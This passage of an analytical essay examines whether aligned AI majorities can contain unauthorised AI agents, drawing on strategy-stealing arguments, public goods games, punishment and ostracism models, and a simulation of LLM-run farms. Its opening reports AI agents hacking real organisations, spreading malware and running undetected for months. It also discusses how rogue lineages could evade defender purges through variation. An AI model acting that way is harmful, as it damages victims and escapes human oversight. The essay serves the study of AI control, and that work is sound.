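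Human accomplices are probably the largest gap in these controls, since a willing person can pass every identity check, open a bank account and sign a payment mandate. Some would do it for money, and others might do it out of loyalty, like the users devoted to GPT-4o. But an accomplice can go to prison, and investigators can question them.

### How long before someone notices

Recent incidents show that agents can stay active for days or months before anyone stops them. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports METR's finding that the July attack lasted six days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the improvised message board. The activity that Asymmetric traced on 55 websites ran from March to September, and the firm began to investigate only after reports that the agents had hacked government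 bodies. Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) reports that Claude models compromised three real organisations. One of the models uploaded malware that ran on 15 systems before it was removed.

All these agents ran on computers that their developers controlled, so the developers could stop them once they discovered them. An agent that rented its own machines could last longer after discovery. But its traffic would no longer be hidden among a large company's ordinary traffic, and its rent, payments and attacks would leave traces with several gatekeepers.

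Growth makes a lineage easier to find. Copies share files, patterns of behaviour and weaknesses, so investigators who find one can search for the rest. Suppose a lineage grows with an R of 1.1 per period, but every 20 periods defenders identify its common features and remove 90% of it. It grows 6.7-fold between purges, yet each cycle ends with about a third fewer copies than it began with. To escape this decline, copies would have to differ enough that no single search finds most of them. That variation would also give selection more differences to act on.

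## Whether an aligned majority can keep its share by copying rivals' strategies

Even an unauthorised agent that found machines, money and customers would start with a tiny share of the world's resources. If people with well-behaved AI held nearly all the rest, they might keep their share just by competing equally hard. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) imagines that misaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control 99%. Suppose the humans split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and as good at gaining influence. By symmetry, each of the 100 competitors should expect 1% of the influence over the long-run future, so humans would keep about 99%.

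This reasoning depends on the assumption in the essay's title, which is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much influence. That influence must also be flexible, because people don't yet know what they want in the long run and need to be able to decide later. Making money fits the assumption well, since an aligned AI can earn it the same way a misaligned one does and pay it into its owners' account. In the replicator equation, the assumption makes the two kinds of agent equally fit, so their shares don't change.

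The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory, where it means using a strategy that the opponent could have used. Christiano expects an aligned AI to find good strategies by the same methods as a misaligned rival, so it wouldn't need to spy on the rival and copy its moves.

### When symmetry protects a majority

The mathematical basis is a result in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In a unit-sum game, each player receives a nonnegative share of some total, and the shares always add up to 1, so one player can gain only what others lose. The game is symmetric if a player's share depends on what everyone does and not on who does it.

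Taylor proves that a coalition of at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the total if it knows everyone else's strategy. Christiano's case is k = 100. The coalition splits into k − 1 groups, each as large as the opposing side, and each group independently follows the opposing side's strategy. By symmetry, these groups and the opposing side all expect the same share, so the opposing side can expect at most 1/k of the total.

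The guarantee is weaker for smaller majorities, because some players may be left over after the split. A reader of Taylor's post pointed out that a coalition with almost two-thirds of the players may be unable to get more than half of the total. For example, in a five-player game, each player starts with a dollar and picks red or blue. Everyone who picked the more popular colour pays their dollar to those who picked the other, who split the money equally. (If all five pick the same colour, nobody pays.) If two allies pick different colours, the other three do best by splitting two and one, but they still end up with only $2.50 of the $5, or 50% of the money for 60% of the players.

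The aligned majority must also be able to use what it knows about its rivals. Taylor notes that the best way to gain resources depends on an agent's circumstances, such as its location. The majority would therefore have to copy how its rivals choose plans to suit their circumstances, and it isn't obvious how to infer that from their actions.

### Where copying breaks down

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. In a comment on the essay, Lukas Finnveden sorted most of them into three groups, and the table roughly follows those groups.

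| Why the majority cannot match its rivals | Failures on Christiano's list |
|---|---|
| Some goals are easier to pursue | People can build capable AI but cannot align it. Institutions drift towards goals that are easy to measure. Simple values are easier to persuade people of, and easier to coordinate around. |
| The game is not unit-sum | Some players threaten to destroy things unless they get their way. Others take risks that careful players won't. |
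| People want other things besides influence | They need to stay alive, and to talk to one another without being manipulated. They spend resources on the present and object to some ways of getting more. |
| Outside the three groups | Values drift from one generation to the next. Some influence may run through simulated civilisations. |

Christiano considers alignment the most important item. If every sufficiently capable AI wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy for someone who wanted paperclips and useless to anyone else. A milder version arises when AI serves goals that are easy to check, such as profit, better than it serves its owners' long-term interests. Owners who cared only about profit would then get more from the same AI than owners with other goals.

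Wei Dai argued in the comments that human oversight could prevent copying. Someone playing chess against a superhuman program, with another superhuman program on their side, may realise that their opponent is getting better positions, but they can't do the same unless they let their own program choose the moves. Christiano replied that an aligned AI could pursue flexible influence directly, using all it knows about which resources will be valuable, and ask its owners afterwards what to do with them. This would keep the AI competitive if its owners accept plans they don't fully understand. A company that requires a person to understand and approve each step could not use this approach.

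Scruples about methods are the item on Christiano's list most directly related to safety constraints. Christiano grants that an agent without them could gain an advantage, and that strong scruples would probably break the assumption "unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous". He expects the effect to be small, since most of what people want in the short term is compatible with defending themselves and gaining resources, but he isn't confident of this.

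The influence a majority loses by spending on the present is easier to calculate. Christiano supposes that the misaligned AI invests everything in influencing the future, while humans invest a tenth of what they have. The ratio of investments is then 1 to 9.9, which gives the AI about 9% of the influence instead of 1%. He calls this a one-time advantage and adds that a majority could win back some of it by taxing savers. The advantage is one-time only if people set aside their spending money once and reinvest the rest in full. If they keep consuming part of their income, they fall further behind every round, just as agents do when they transfer part of their income to humans.

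Threats are harder to copy. In Christiano's example, agents with 1% of resources threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, and the majority can't answer with the same threat. He has no strong view on how serious this problem is. Human bodies are a similar weakness, because an AI that needs no food or air could threaten to release an engineered plague. But machines depend on complex infrastructure, which may be the greater weakness.

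Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is a good enough approximation to reason with. In a poll on the essay's page, 23 readers gave a probability that the approximation is good enough. Their median was 28%, and only four put it above 50%. The group was small and self-selected, so the poll is weak evidence about the assumption.

### A careful player surrenders

Wei Dai later devised a small game in which two players have the same means and one of them gives up anyway. At most one player can win. Player A would like to win but thinks a victory for B would be almost as good, while Player B cares only about winning.

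| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing the button ends the game, with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both players lose. If A surrenders, B wins. If A passes, B has the same three options, and pressing the button now gives B the 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

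To solve the game, start with B's turn. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and surrendering is worth nothing. B will therefore press. A can foresee this, so A's options are worth:

- press: 0.6 × 3 = 1.8
- pass, after which B presses: 0.6 × 2 = 1.2
- surrender: 2

A surrenders, and B wins without touching the button.

A had the same button as B and the first chance to use it. If A had placed no value on a victory for B, pressing would have been A's best move, and A would have won 60% of the time. A surrenders because pressing risks an outcome A considers much worse than losing to B. A makes the same choice whenever it values B's victory at more than 1.8, which is 60% of the value it places on its own victory.

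Taylor's theorem does not apply here because the game isn't unit-sum. The two players' values add up to 3 if A wins, 5 if B wins and 0 if both lose. An agreement wouldn't help A either. A would prefer that both players pass, which is worth 2.5 to A and 1.5 to B, but B gets 3 if A surrenders, so B has no reason to promise not to press.

One reply to Wei Dai was that competition would be close to unit-sum once people had solved alignment, at least for those who care mostly about resources in the far future. They would see a rival's gain as their own loss. That may be right about such people, but it means the majority's weakness depends on its values. The more it cares about avoiding catastrophe compared with winning, the more it will concede to a rival that cares only about winning.

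### Competitors that only want to grow

*Can goodness compete?*, a talk Carlsmith gave in July 2025, is also mainly about values. Carlsmith sets aside the difficulty of aligning AI and asks whether some values would lose even if AI served them perfectly. He treats this as a separate problem from arms races and other contests that leave everyone worse off, where all sides would gain from a binding agreement to stop. Better technology may make such agreements easier to enforce.

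Most agents that gather resources want them for some later purpose. A utilitarian and an AI that wants paperclips would both save first and spend later, so they could follow identical strategies until the end, and neither would gain on the other. Carlsmith's harder case is a "locust-like" agent, which only wants to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn an entire galaxy to travel 1% faster to the next, which even a paperclip maximiser would find wasteful.

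A model that Wei Dai used in a related discussion shows what saving can cost. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second by burning what they own. If a player burns c and its rival burns d, the player ends up with

(0.5 − c) + c / (c + d)

where the first term is what remains of the first galaxy and the second is the share won of the next. Two players who want to keep resources will each burn 0.25 if they can't make an agreement. If one of them faces a locust, which burns all of its 0.5, the best response is to burn about 0.21.

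| Situation | Player burns | Rival burns | Player's share of the second galaxy | Player's total, in galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep an agreement to burn almost nothing | About 0 | About 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Both want resources, with no agreement | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.75 |
| Rival is a locust, and the player responds as its values recommend | 0.21 | 0.5 | 29% | 0.59 |
| Rival is a locust, and the player matches it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.50 |

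The player can hold its share against a locust by copying it, but then has less left to use than if it had accepted a smaller share. Accepting the smaller share is therefore better in a single contest, but it is dangerous over many, because the locust enters the next contest with more resources. An agreement would not solve this, because the locust already gets 71% of the second galaxy without one and does not consider burning the first a waste.

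The model assumes that a player's share of the new galaxy is proportional to the resources it burns. One participant in the discussion doubted this, arguing that a tiny fraction of a civilisation's resources might be enough to send probes at nearly the maximum possible speed. An agent that saved the rest would then lose very little. Wei Dai answered that extra resources could still be used to build more ships.

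How much a locust can take also depends on whether territory is easier to defend than to attack. Carlsmith knows people who are confident that defence would be easier in space, but he doesn't rely on their confidence. A commenter on the talk put the probability of this at about 80% and concluded that leaving locusts unopposed would lose about 20% of the future's value. The 80% is a personal judgement, based on how far away things in space are and how hard they are to reach quickly. The commenter got 20% by assuming that locusts take everything if attack is easier and nothing if defence is easier. If locusts gained a tenth of the resources even when defence is easier, by reaching unclaimed places first, the expected loss would be 28%.

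The same commenter added two other ways for a minority to do damage. In a race to launch probes, anyone who stopped to think about what to do with the universe could be at a disadvantage. The other is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would destroy everything it reached. If it is physically possible to trigger this, an agent with very few resources could ruin the future for everyone. A large share of resources would give the majority little protection unless it could police every place where someone might try to trigger it.

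An audience member suggested that some failures of the assumption could favour good values, since bad agents may have scruples and weaknesses too. Carlsmith agreed that choosing the competitor himself made his argument easier. For almost any set of values, some other set would probably beat it, but agents with those values may never arise. He still worries that selection pushes towards such agents, because those that come to value power for its own sake may gain an advantage over those that value it only as a means. He also lists rules against lying, cheating and stealing as possible disadvantages, and these don't depend on a competitor with such unusual values.

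Carlsmith proposes restricting competition, either by stopping people from creating locust-like agents or by keeping such agents too small to be a threat. This also frightens him, because the control required could become oppressive or halt progress. Christiano notes that a majority need not copy a harmful strategy when it can stop the minority from using it.

For constrained agents, making a rival's strategy unprofitable matters more than copying it. Copying can preserve a majority's share only if the majority is willing and able to use the same strategies. Constrained agents can match a rival's better software, cheaper hardware or harder work, but they cannot use fraud or blackmail and remain constrained. Their larger numbers help against those strategies only if enough of them act together to make fraud and blackmail unprofitable.

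## How punishment and ostracism keep rule-breakers rare

A majority that refuses to copy fraud can also try to make it unprofitable. Human groups do this in two main ways. In costly punishment, someone accepts a loss to impose a larger one on a rule-breaker. In ostracism, the others refuse to deal with the rule-breaker or shut them out of the group. Economists and biologists study both with the public goods game, in which everyone gains if all contribute, but each player gains more by letting the others contribute.

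### A game that rewards free riding

Five players each have one unit of money, which they can keep or put into a common pot. Money in the pot triples and is split equally among all five, so each unit contributed returns 0.6 to every player. Each player gains 2 if everyone contributes and nothing if nobody does. A defector, who keeps their unit, saves 1 and gives up 0.6, so they end up with 0.4 more than if they had contributed, whatever the others do.

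If each contributor can pay 0.1 to fine a defector 0.2, a defector fined by four contributors loses 0.8 and ends up 0.4 worse off than if they had contributed. Two fines would only cancel the gain from defecting, so deterrence takes at least three.

*The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2012) gives formulas for a large population that forms new random groups for each game. With the numbers above, a few defectors cannot spread among contributors as long as more than half of the population punishes. Reaching that share is much harder. A lone punisher grouped with four defectors loses 0.4 by contributing and another 0.4 in fees, while each defector still comes out 0.4 ahead. In a population of only punishers and defectors, punishers become more common only once they make up more than two-thirds. Fines can therefore maintain a rule that most of the population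 already enforces, but they are a poor way to establish one.

### Contributors who leave punishment to others

Players who contribute but never punish can weaken even an established system of fines. Researchers call this second-order free riding, because these players benefit from the cooperation that punishers maintain without paying the fees for punishing.

If 1% of players defect, the average punisher spends 0.004 per game on fining them, or about 0.2% of its income. This small expense puts punishers at a steady disadvantage to second-order free riders, who cooperate but don't punish. If income determined how many successors each type left, and defectors stayed at 1%, second-order free riders would grow from 1% of the population to half in about 2,300 rounds. Fines would then no longer deter anyone, and defectors could spread.

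Rarer defection slows this process without stopping it. At one defector in 10,000, it would take about 230,000 rounds. If nobody defects, punishers and second-order free riders earn the same and behave identically, so their shares drift up and down by chance. Sigmund (2007), in *Punish or perish?*, points out that a population can lose its punishers this way, and become vulnerable to defectors, while everyone is still contributing.

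### What people do when they can fine one another

Players who cared only about their own money would never pay to fine anyone, so the threat of fines would be empty. Real people, however, do pay to fine others. Sigmund describes an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter in which groups played six rounds without fines and then six with them. Without fines, contributions started at slightly over half of what players had and fell from round to round. With fines, they started close to 60% and rose quickly, approaching the maximum in groups that stayed together.

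Contributions also rose when the experimenters formed new groups after every round, so that nobody met the same player twice. Punishing a defector in that version might reform them, but only strangers would benefit, not the punisher. People also give up money to punish in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. Responders usually reject offers below 20% of the sum.

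But fines are expensive, and average income in Fehr and Gächter's experiment was usually lower in the rounds with fines than in those without. Players seldom need to fine anyone once nearly everyone contributes, so the short length of early experiments may be part of the reason. Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the Commons*, note that many ended after six or ten rounds, before the cooperation had time to make up for the cost of the fines.

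Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let players choose before each round between a group that allowed fines and one that didn't. Most began in the group without fines, but nearly all eventually moved to the other, where contributions were much higher. Players could compare both groups' results, so fines attracted members by making their group richer. Fines can't attract members this way when people can't see or join the better-run group.

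Punishers sometimes target cooperators. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same public goods game in 16 cities and found that some players fined people who had contributed more than the punishers themselves had. Fines raised contributions much less in cities where this was common. Punishment can therefore protect free riders if they are the ones using it.

Punishment may also be bad for the punisher. In *Winners don't punish*, Dreber and colleagues (2008) had pairs of people play a repeated game in which they could cooperate, defect or pay to punish. The option to punish increased cooperation but not average earnings, and the people who earned most punished least. But in a two-player game, a player can retaliate by withholding cooperation, so fines were less useful than they would be in a larger group.

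These experiments are good evidence that many people will punish others even when doing so leaves them worse off. The experiments last too few rounds to show whether such people would keep their share of a population over generations, so that question has to be studied with models.

### Punishing people who do not punish

In 1992 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson examined the remedy of also punishing second-order free riders, the players who don't punish defectors. In the five-player game, a player who refused to fine defectors would save 0.004 per game on average but could face fines of 0.8 when the others noticed.

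Fining players who fail to punish defectors raises the same problem again, because some players will fine defectors but not those who fail to punish them. Somebody must then punish these players too. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, accept that an endless chain of such duties is logically coherent but call it "a mathematical trick". Sigmund adds that experiments have not found evidence of higher-order punishment.

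Henrich and Boyd propose that people's habit of copying the majority could end the chain. Copying has to outweigh the money a person would make by breaking the rule. To maintain contributions without any punishment, people would have to give more than half of their weight to what is common and less than half to what is profitable, which would leave a society almost unable to adopt anything new. Maintaining punishment takes far less conformity, because punishers seldom have to act when nearly everyone contributes. The weight needed is roughly

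e · φ / ρ

where e is the rate at which people break the rule by mistake, φ is the cost of punishing and ρ is the loss it imposes. With mistakes in 1% of cases and fines that cost half as much as they take, the weight is about 0.5%. At higher levels of punishment the savings shrink further, so even weaker conformity is enough.

Conformity plausibly explains why an established custom of punishment lasts. It makes it harder to explain how the custom began, because in a population of defectors conformity favours defection. It would also preserve a bad rule as readily as a good one. Boyd and Richerson make this point in the title of their paper, *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*.

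### Withholding help

Punishing someone by withholding a favour lets the punisher keep the resources the favour would have taken. Panchanathan and Boyd (2004), in *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem*, model this kind of punishment. Members of a group first decide whether to contribute to a joint project. In each later period, one member needs help, which the others can give at a small loss to themselves. "Shunners" contribute to the project and help anyone in good standing, but never help those who failed to contribute.

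In one example, groups have 100 members. Contributing lowers a member's payoff by 5, and each act of help lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 2. Mutual aid lasts 20 periods on average. By the model's formula, its long-run value to a member is about 18, so nobody gains by refusing to contribute, which saves 5 but forfeits the help.

In the model, occasional mistakes help members who enforce the rules by shunning. When punishers levy fines instead, each accidental offence costs them money and gives an advantage to second-order free riders, who leave the punishing to others. A shunner who withholds help from someone who has lost good standing saves the 1 unit that helping uses up, while a member who helps everybody loses it. Shunners therefore outcompete indiscriminate helpers, and occasional mistakes maintain this advantage by giving them someone to shun.

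Fowler (2005), in *Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, objects that Panchanathan and Boyd's model leaves out people who contribute to the project but accept help without giving any. In Fowler's simplified version, cooperation breaks down when such people enter. But under Panchanathan and Boyd's full rules, anyone who refuses to help a member in good standing loses their standing until they help again. So the objection seems most serious for groups that remember who contributed but lose track of who helped.

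The model works only if everyone knows everyone else's history, but an experiment that Sigmund reviews suggests that reputation can help in practice. In one version, players of a public goods game could only fine one another after each round. In another, they also had rounds in which they could give money to other players or withhold it. Players in the second version fined one another less often, aimed their fines more accurately at free riders, and contributed more.

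### Paying for enforcement in advance

Groups can also pay into a punishment fund before the game begins, much as taxpayers fund a police force. Sigmund and colleagues compare this "pool punishment" with fines that individuals impose afterwards. With a fund, second-order free riders are easy to identify even when there are no defectors, because they have not paid into it, so the group can fine them at once.

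The drawback is that members pay for enforcement even when there is nobody to punish. In one set of simulations, each player gained 2 when everyone contributed, and the enforcement fund cost each player 0.7. Players in a group with a fund therefore earned 1.3, while players who punished individually earned 2 once there was nobody left to punish. Players who stayed out of the game earned 1.

The following results are for a population in which players copy whoever earns more and very rarely try something else at random.

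| Form of punishment | Long-run result if players may stay out of the game | Result if everyone must play |
|---|---|---|
| A fund that fines only defectors | Contributors, defectors and people who stay out each hold sway 2/7 of the time, fund payers 1/7 | All defect |
| A fund that also fines people who have not paid into it | Fund payers take over permanently | All defect |
| Individual fines | Punishers dominate 94% of the time in a population of 92 | All defect |

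The option to stay out of the game lets a population escape universal defection. When everyone defects, people do better by leaving. Once most have left, the few who still play form small groups, and some of these happen to consist entirely of contributors, who prosper and attract imitators. Punishers can then establish themselves among contributors, whereas in a compulsory game they would have to do so in a population of defectors.

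If funds and individual punishers compete, the funds win when they fine everyone who has not paid, and individual punishers win otherwise. But under individual punishment, cooperation collapses and most people stay out when about 1% of players switch strategy at random each time they update. A fund that also fines non-payers survives much higher rates of random switching. This switching plays the same role as conversion does in mutation–selection balance.

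Sigmund and colleagues point to real communities that hire enforcers to protect mountain meadows, irrigation systems and inshore fisheries. Their model does not cover how members set up a fund to pay enforcers or who watches the people who run it. It also leaves out punishment of contributors, which Herrmann and colleagues found in real groups. The people running a corrupt fund could punish the members who paid for it.

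### Waiting for enough supporters

Lone punishers do badly partly because they have no one to punish with them. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) models punishers who act only if enough others in their group are willing to punish. In groups of 18, each would-be punisher first gives up some of its payoff to signal that it is willing. If enough members signal, the punishers contribute to the public good and then punish anyone who doesn't. If too few signal, they neither contribute nor punish, and lose only what they gave up to signal.

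Punishers also lose less when they act together. If contributing reduces a member's payoff by 1, a lone punisher loses 1.5 by punishing one defector. Two punishers lose 0.375 each, and four lose about 0.09 each, for a combined loss of a quarter of the lone punisher's. This pattern is based on fights, in which a badly outnumbered target can do little damage. Without these reductions, punishment lasts only in groups that require many punishers before anyone acts.

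Sending the signal must harm the sender enough to discourage bluffing. Otherwise people could signal, frighten the rest into contributing, and leave the punishing to others. Boyd and colleagues calculate that a signal deters such bluffers if sending it harms them as much as being punished would.

Rare punishers still cannot spread if groups form at random, since they almost never meet enough allies. Boyd and colleagues therefore assume that people are slightly more likely to share a group with their own type, by 7 percentage points when that type is rare. That figure is about the average relatedness in hunter-gatherer groups. It gives a rare punisher an 11% chance of finding at least three more among the 17 other members of its group. Under a rule that required four punishers, this was enough for them to spread from rarity if the group gained four units for each unit a member contributed,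 but not if it gained only two.

This arrangement survives second-order free riders, who contribute because they expect punishment but do not punish others. In a group with exactly four punishers, the minimum needed, a punisher who quits ends the cooperation and is worse off. Free riders can therefore spread only until too many groups fall below the threshold, and the population settles at a mix of punishers and free riders. With a threshold of four out of 18, groups achieve about two-thirds of the gains available at higher thresholds. A minority can thus enforce a rule if its members can find one another and everyone can see how many there are.

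### Why ostracism can pay for itself

A fine takes money from the defector without giving it to the punisher. Excluding the defector can benefit the punisher, because fewer players then share the pot. In the five-player game, four contributors and one defector create a pot of 12. Split five ways, it gives each player 2.4, so each contributor gains 1.4 after subtracting their contribution of 1. If they exclude the defector, each gets 3 and gains 2. Any contributor who could exclude the defector for less than 0.6 would profit from doing so, even if the other three paid nothing toward it.

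Players can therefore exclude others out of self-interest. The comparison below applies Sasaki and Uchida's formulas to the five-player game, assuming that an excluder always succeeds and an excluded player earns nothing.

| | Fines of 0.2 that cost 0.1 | Exclusion that costs 0.1 per defector |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings of a lone punisher or excluder among defectors | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| Share of the population at which they begin to gain on defectors | Two-thirds | Any |
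| Share needed to stop a few defectors from spreading among contributors | 50% | 4.5% |
| When they gain on contributors who leave the work to others | Never | While they are below 45% of the population and some players defect |

The result in the last row is possible because excluders never have to share with defectors, whereas other contributors often end up in groups where nobody excludes them. Within any one group, a contributor who leaves the excluding to others saves the fee, but while excluders are scarce, the advantage of not sharing with defectors is larger than the fee. As excluders become common, other contributors can rely on them, and the two types settle into a mixture that defectors cannot invade.

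Exclusion can work even when individual excluders often fail. If each fails half the time, a defector who faces four of them has a 1 in 16 chance of staying in. *Competitions between prosocial exclusions and punishments in finite populations* (Liu, Chen and Szolnoki, 2017) also finds that exclusion beats the corresponding form of punishment, whether or not players may stay out of the game. In the simulations in *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nakamaru and Yokoyama, 2014), cooperation collapsed in groups that anyone could join but lasted in groups where every member had to approve a newcomer.

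People also contribute more under threat of expulsion. When Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) let members of a public goods group vote to expel one another, contributions rose close to the maximum.

The excluder's advantage in the table depends on whether the group's benefit can be withheld. A lone excluder profits because their contribution triples and they can keep all of it. That may be possible with a harvest or a shared workshop, but nobody can shut a neighbour out of clean air. The excluder must also be able to exclude several defectors at once. If they could exclude only one of four, the other three would take most of the pot, and the excluder would lose money.

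Checking who has contributed also lowers an excluder's payoff, though Sasaki and Uchida assume that the loss is close to zero. If checking reduced excluders' payoffs noticeably in every game, contributors who did not check would outcompete them whenever defectors were rare. Second-order free riding would return, and some defectors would survive, just as some constraint-free agents do when their partners lose payoff by checking them.

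### When shutting people out fails

Ostracism hurts less if the people a group rejects can earn a living elsewhere. Suppose that a defector in the five-player game has a chance d of exclusion, and that excluded players earn v outside the group. Contributing earns 2, and undetected defection earns 2.4, so exclusion deters defection only if

d > 0.4 / (2.4 − v)

| Earnings outside the group | Chance of exclusion needed to deter defection |
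|---|---|
| 0 | 17% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 1.8 | 67% |
| 2 or more | No chance is high enough |

Pure defectors have little to offer one another, because a group in which nobody contributes produces nothing. People who cheat outsiders but keep their promises to each other are a harder case, since they can trade among themselves and raise v. Similarly, in Panchanathan and Boyd's model, if most people help one another without caring who contributed to the joint project, a few shunners who refuse to help this majority lose its help in return. Refusing to deal with someone is a serious penalty only if the refusers have more to offer than the rule-breaker's other partners.

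Disguise lowers d, and a defector who can return under a new name also spends less time excluded. Even if defectors earned nothing between groups, they would still do better than contributors as long as they spent less than a sixth of their time looking for their next group. Groups can refuse strangers, as in Nakamaru and Yokoyama's simulations, but they then also lose honest newcomers.

Delays in excluding defectors help them, as disguise does. *Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions* (2022) studies games in which excluders must first identify the free riders, and finds that selection can favour cooperation when exclusion is timely. In a ten-round version of the five-player game, a defector expelled after the eighth round has earned 19.2, less than the 20 that a contributor earns over all ten. A defector expelled after the ninth has earned 21.6, more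 than the contributor, so expulsion that late is no deterrent.

A group may also be unwilling to expel a rule-breaker who contributes a lot. If one of the five players puts in 2 units and the others put in 1 each, the tripled pot is 18 and everyone gets 3.6. Without that player, the other four get 3 each. They are better off putting up with the player's misconduct as long as it reduces each of their payoffs by less than 0.6. A fine would let them keep the contribution and still discourage the misconduct, but somebody would have to give up part of their own payoff to impose it, and the valuable player could threaten to leave.

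## Whether AI agents shun or report deviant agents

Human groups can keep rule-breakers rare by shunning them, as long as the people who shun have more to offer than the rule-breaker's other partners. Chassang examines whether AI agents could do the same when only humans benefit from the rule. In the beer-making model economy, half of the farms grow barley and half grow hops, so each needs a partner of the other kind. Any beer a farm keeps instead of sending to humans helps it take over more farms.

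This setup is a harder test for ostracism than a public goods game, in which contributors get back some of what they give. Agents get nothing back for the beer they send to humans, so a population that shares has less to invest than one that doesn't, even if every agent follows the rule.

### Who trades with whom

In the examples below, agents that share send half of their beer to humans.

| Type of agent | Shares with humans | Refuses to trade with |
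|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Never | Nobody |
| Altruist | Always | Nobody |
| Enforcer | Always | Agents that do not share |
| Norm enforcer | Always | Agents that do not share, and agents that do not shun as it does |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | Only when its own type has a large majority | All other types, but only when its own type has a majority |

Enforcers keep selfish agents out but trade with altruists, who share and leave the shunning to others. This is another case of second-order free riding. Selection doesn't remove the altruists, and once they have replaced enough enforcers, selfish agents can spread.

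Adding another requirement does not solve the problem. Suppose agents also refuse partners who trade with the selfish. An agent can then drop the new requirement without losing any trades, because nobody checks for it. Under Chassang's Proposition 1, any finite chain of requirements can unravel in this way, starting from the last one. A population of only selfish agents, by contrast, is stable, because a newcomer that shares has less to invest than its neighbours, and one that shuns selfish agents has nobody to trade with.

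Norm enforcers avoid the unravelling by trading only with agents that share and that have this same trading rule. An agent that drops either part of the rule loses its partners.

Let u be the selfish share of a population that otherwise consists of norm enforcers. A norm enforcer finds a willing partner with probability 1 − u and keeps half of its beer, so its fitness is 0.5 · (1 − u). A selfish agent can trade only with other selfish agents but keeps everything, so its fitness is u. Norm enforcers are fitter when

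0.5 · (1 − u) > u

which means that u is below one third. At 10% selfish agents, norm enforcers have a fitness of 0.45 and selfish agents only 0.10. At 40%, the figures are 0.30 and 0.40, and the selfish agents take over. Proposition 2 states the general result that norm enforcers repel any rare entrant. A cheaper rule leaves more room for error: if agents sent only a tenth of their beer to humans, norm enforcers could repel selfish agents up to a share of 47%.

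### Fixation in a small population

This calculation assumes that the population is very large and that selfish agents enter it only once. In a small population with repeated mutation, selfish agents can pass the one-third mark by chance. A variant's fixation probability is the chance that it spreads from a single agent to the whole of a finite population if no further mutations occur.

For N agents that share a fraction s of their output, Chassang's Proposition 3 gives these probabilities:

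- one selfish agent among norm enforcers: 1 / (2 − s)^(N − 1)
- one norm enforcer among selfish agents: ((1 − s) / (2 − s))^(N − 1)

With 10 agents and half of output shared, a single selfish mutant has a 2.6% chance of taking over a population of norm enforcers, while a single norm enforcer has a 0.005% chance of taking over a population of selfish agents. A mutant with no advantage or disadvantage would have a 10% chance, so norm enforcers resist selfish agents, but selfish agents resist norm enforcers far better. If mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions, the population is nearly always all one type, and it changes from norm enforcers to selfish agents 512 times as readily as it changes back. Norm enforcers therefore make up the whole population only about 0.2% of the time.

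That figure describes the very long run, and the time it takes to get there depends heavily on population size. Among 10 norm enforcers, one selfish mutant in 38 takes over on average. Among 100, about one in 270 quadrillion does, so if mutants arrived one at a time, a population that size could last indefinitely for practical purposes. The greater danger to a large population is that many agents lose the rule at about the same time.

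Norm enforcers do badly as a minority because they keep sharing and refusing trades when this can no longer protect the rule. Pragmatic norm enforcers trade with everyone until they have a majority, and they share nothing until that majority is larger still. According to Proposition 4, they hold the population at least half the time if they start sharing only when they exceed a certain fraction of the population, which is two thirds when they share half of their output. Above two thirds, an agent that gives away half its output still grows at least as fast as selfish agents that can trade only among themselves.

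The table applies Chassang's formulas to 10 agents. It assumes that pragmatic agents begin to shun once they make up half of the population and share in full once they make up 70%.

| | Norm enforcers | Pragmatic norm enforcers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one selfish agent takes over from them | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| Chance that one of them takes over from selfish agents | 0.005% | 13% |
| Share of the time they hold the population | 0.2% | 94% |

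When pragmatic agents are outnumbered, they give humans nothing. That may be acceptable if the agents are meant to give humans goods, since an agent that sends humans less beer now can send more later. It is worse if the agents are meant to refrain from doing harm, because an agent that stays out of other people's computers only while most of its peers do would join an attack once enough of them had joined.

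### A hundred farms run by language models

Chassang also simulated the economy with 100 farms, using OpenAI's gpt-6-luna to make every decision. Each farm had a constitution of up to ten written principles, which a potential partner could read before agreeing to trade. All farms in a run started with the same constitution, which was one of four versions. Three versions instructed farms to return at least half of their beer to humans, while the pragmatic one did so only if the trading partner was also committed to sharing. In each round, 40 farms died and new ones replaced them. Each new farm inherited its constitution from another farm, and farms that had invested more were more likely to pass theirs on.

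Constitutions also changed between rounds. There was a 25% chance that the model would rewrite one of a farm's ten principles from scratch, using only what had happened to the farm in the latest round. Every farm then revised its whole list. The constitution was a farm's only memory, so rules about humans left less room for notes on which seeds gave the best harvest.

The results are averages over ten runs of 100 rounds. Chassang calls the share of beer that went to humans the alignment share.

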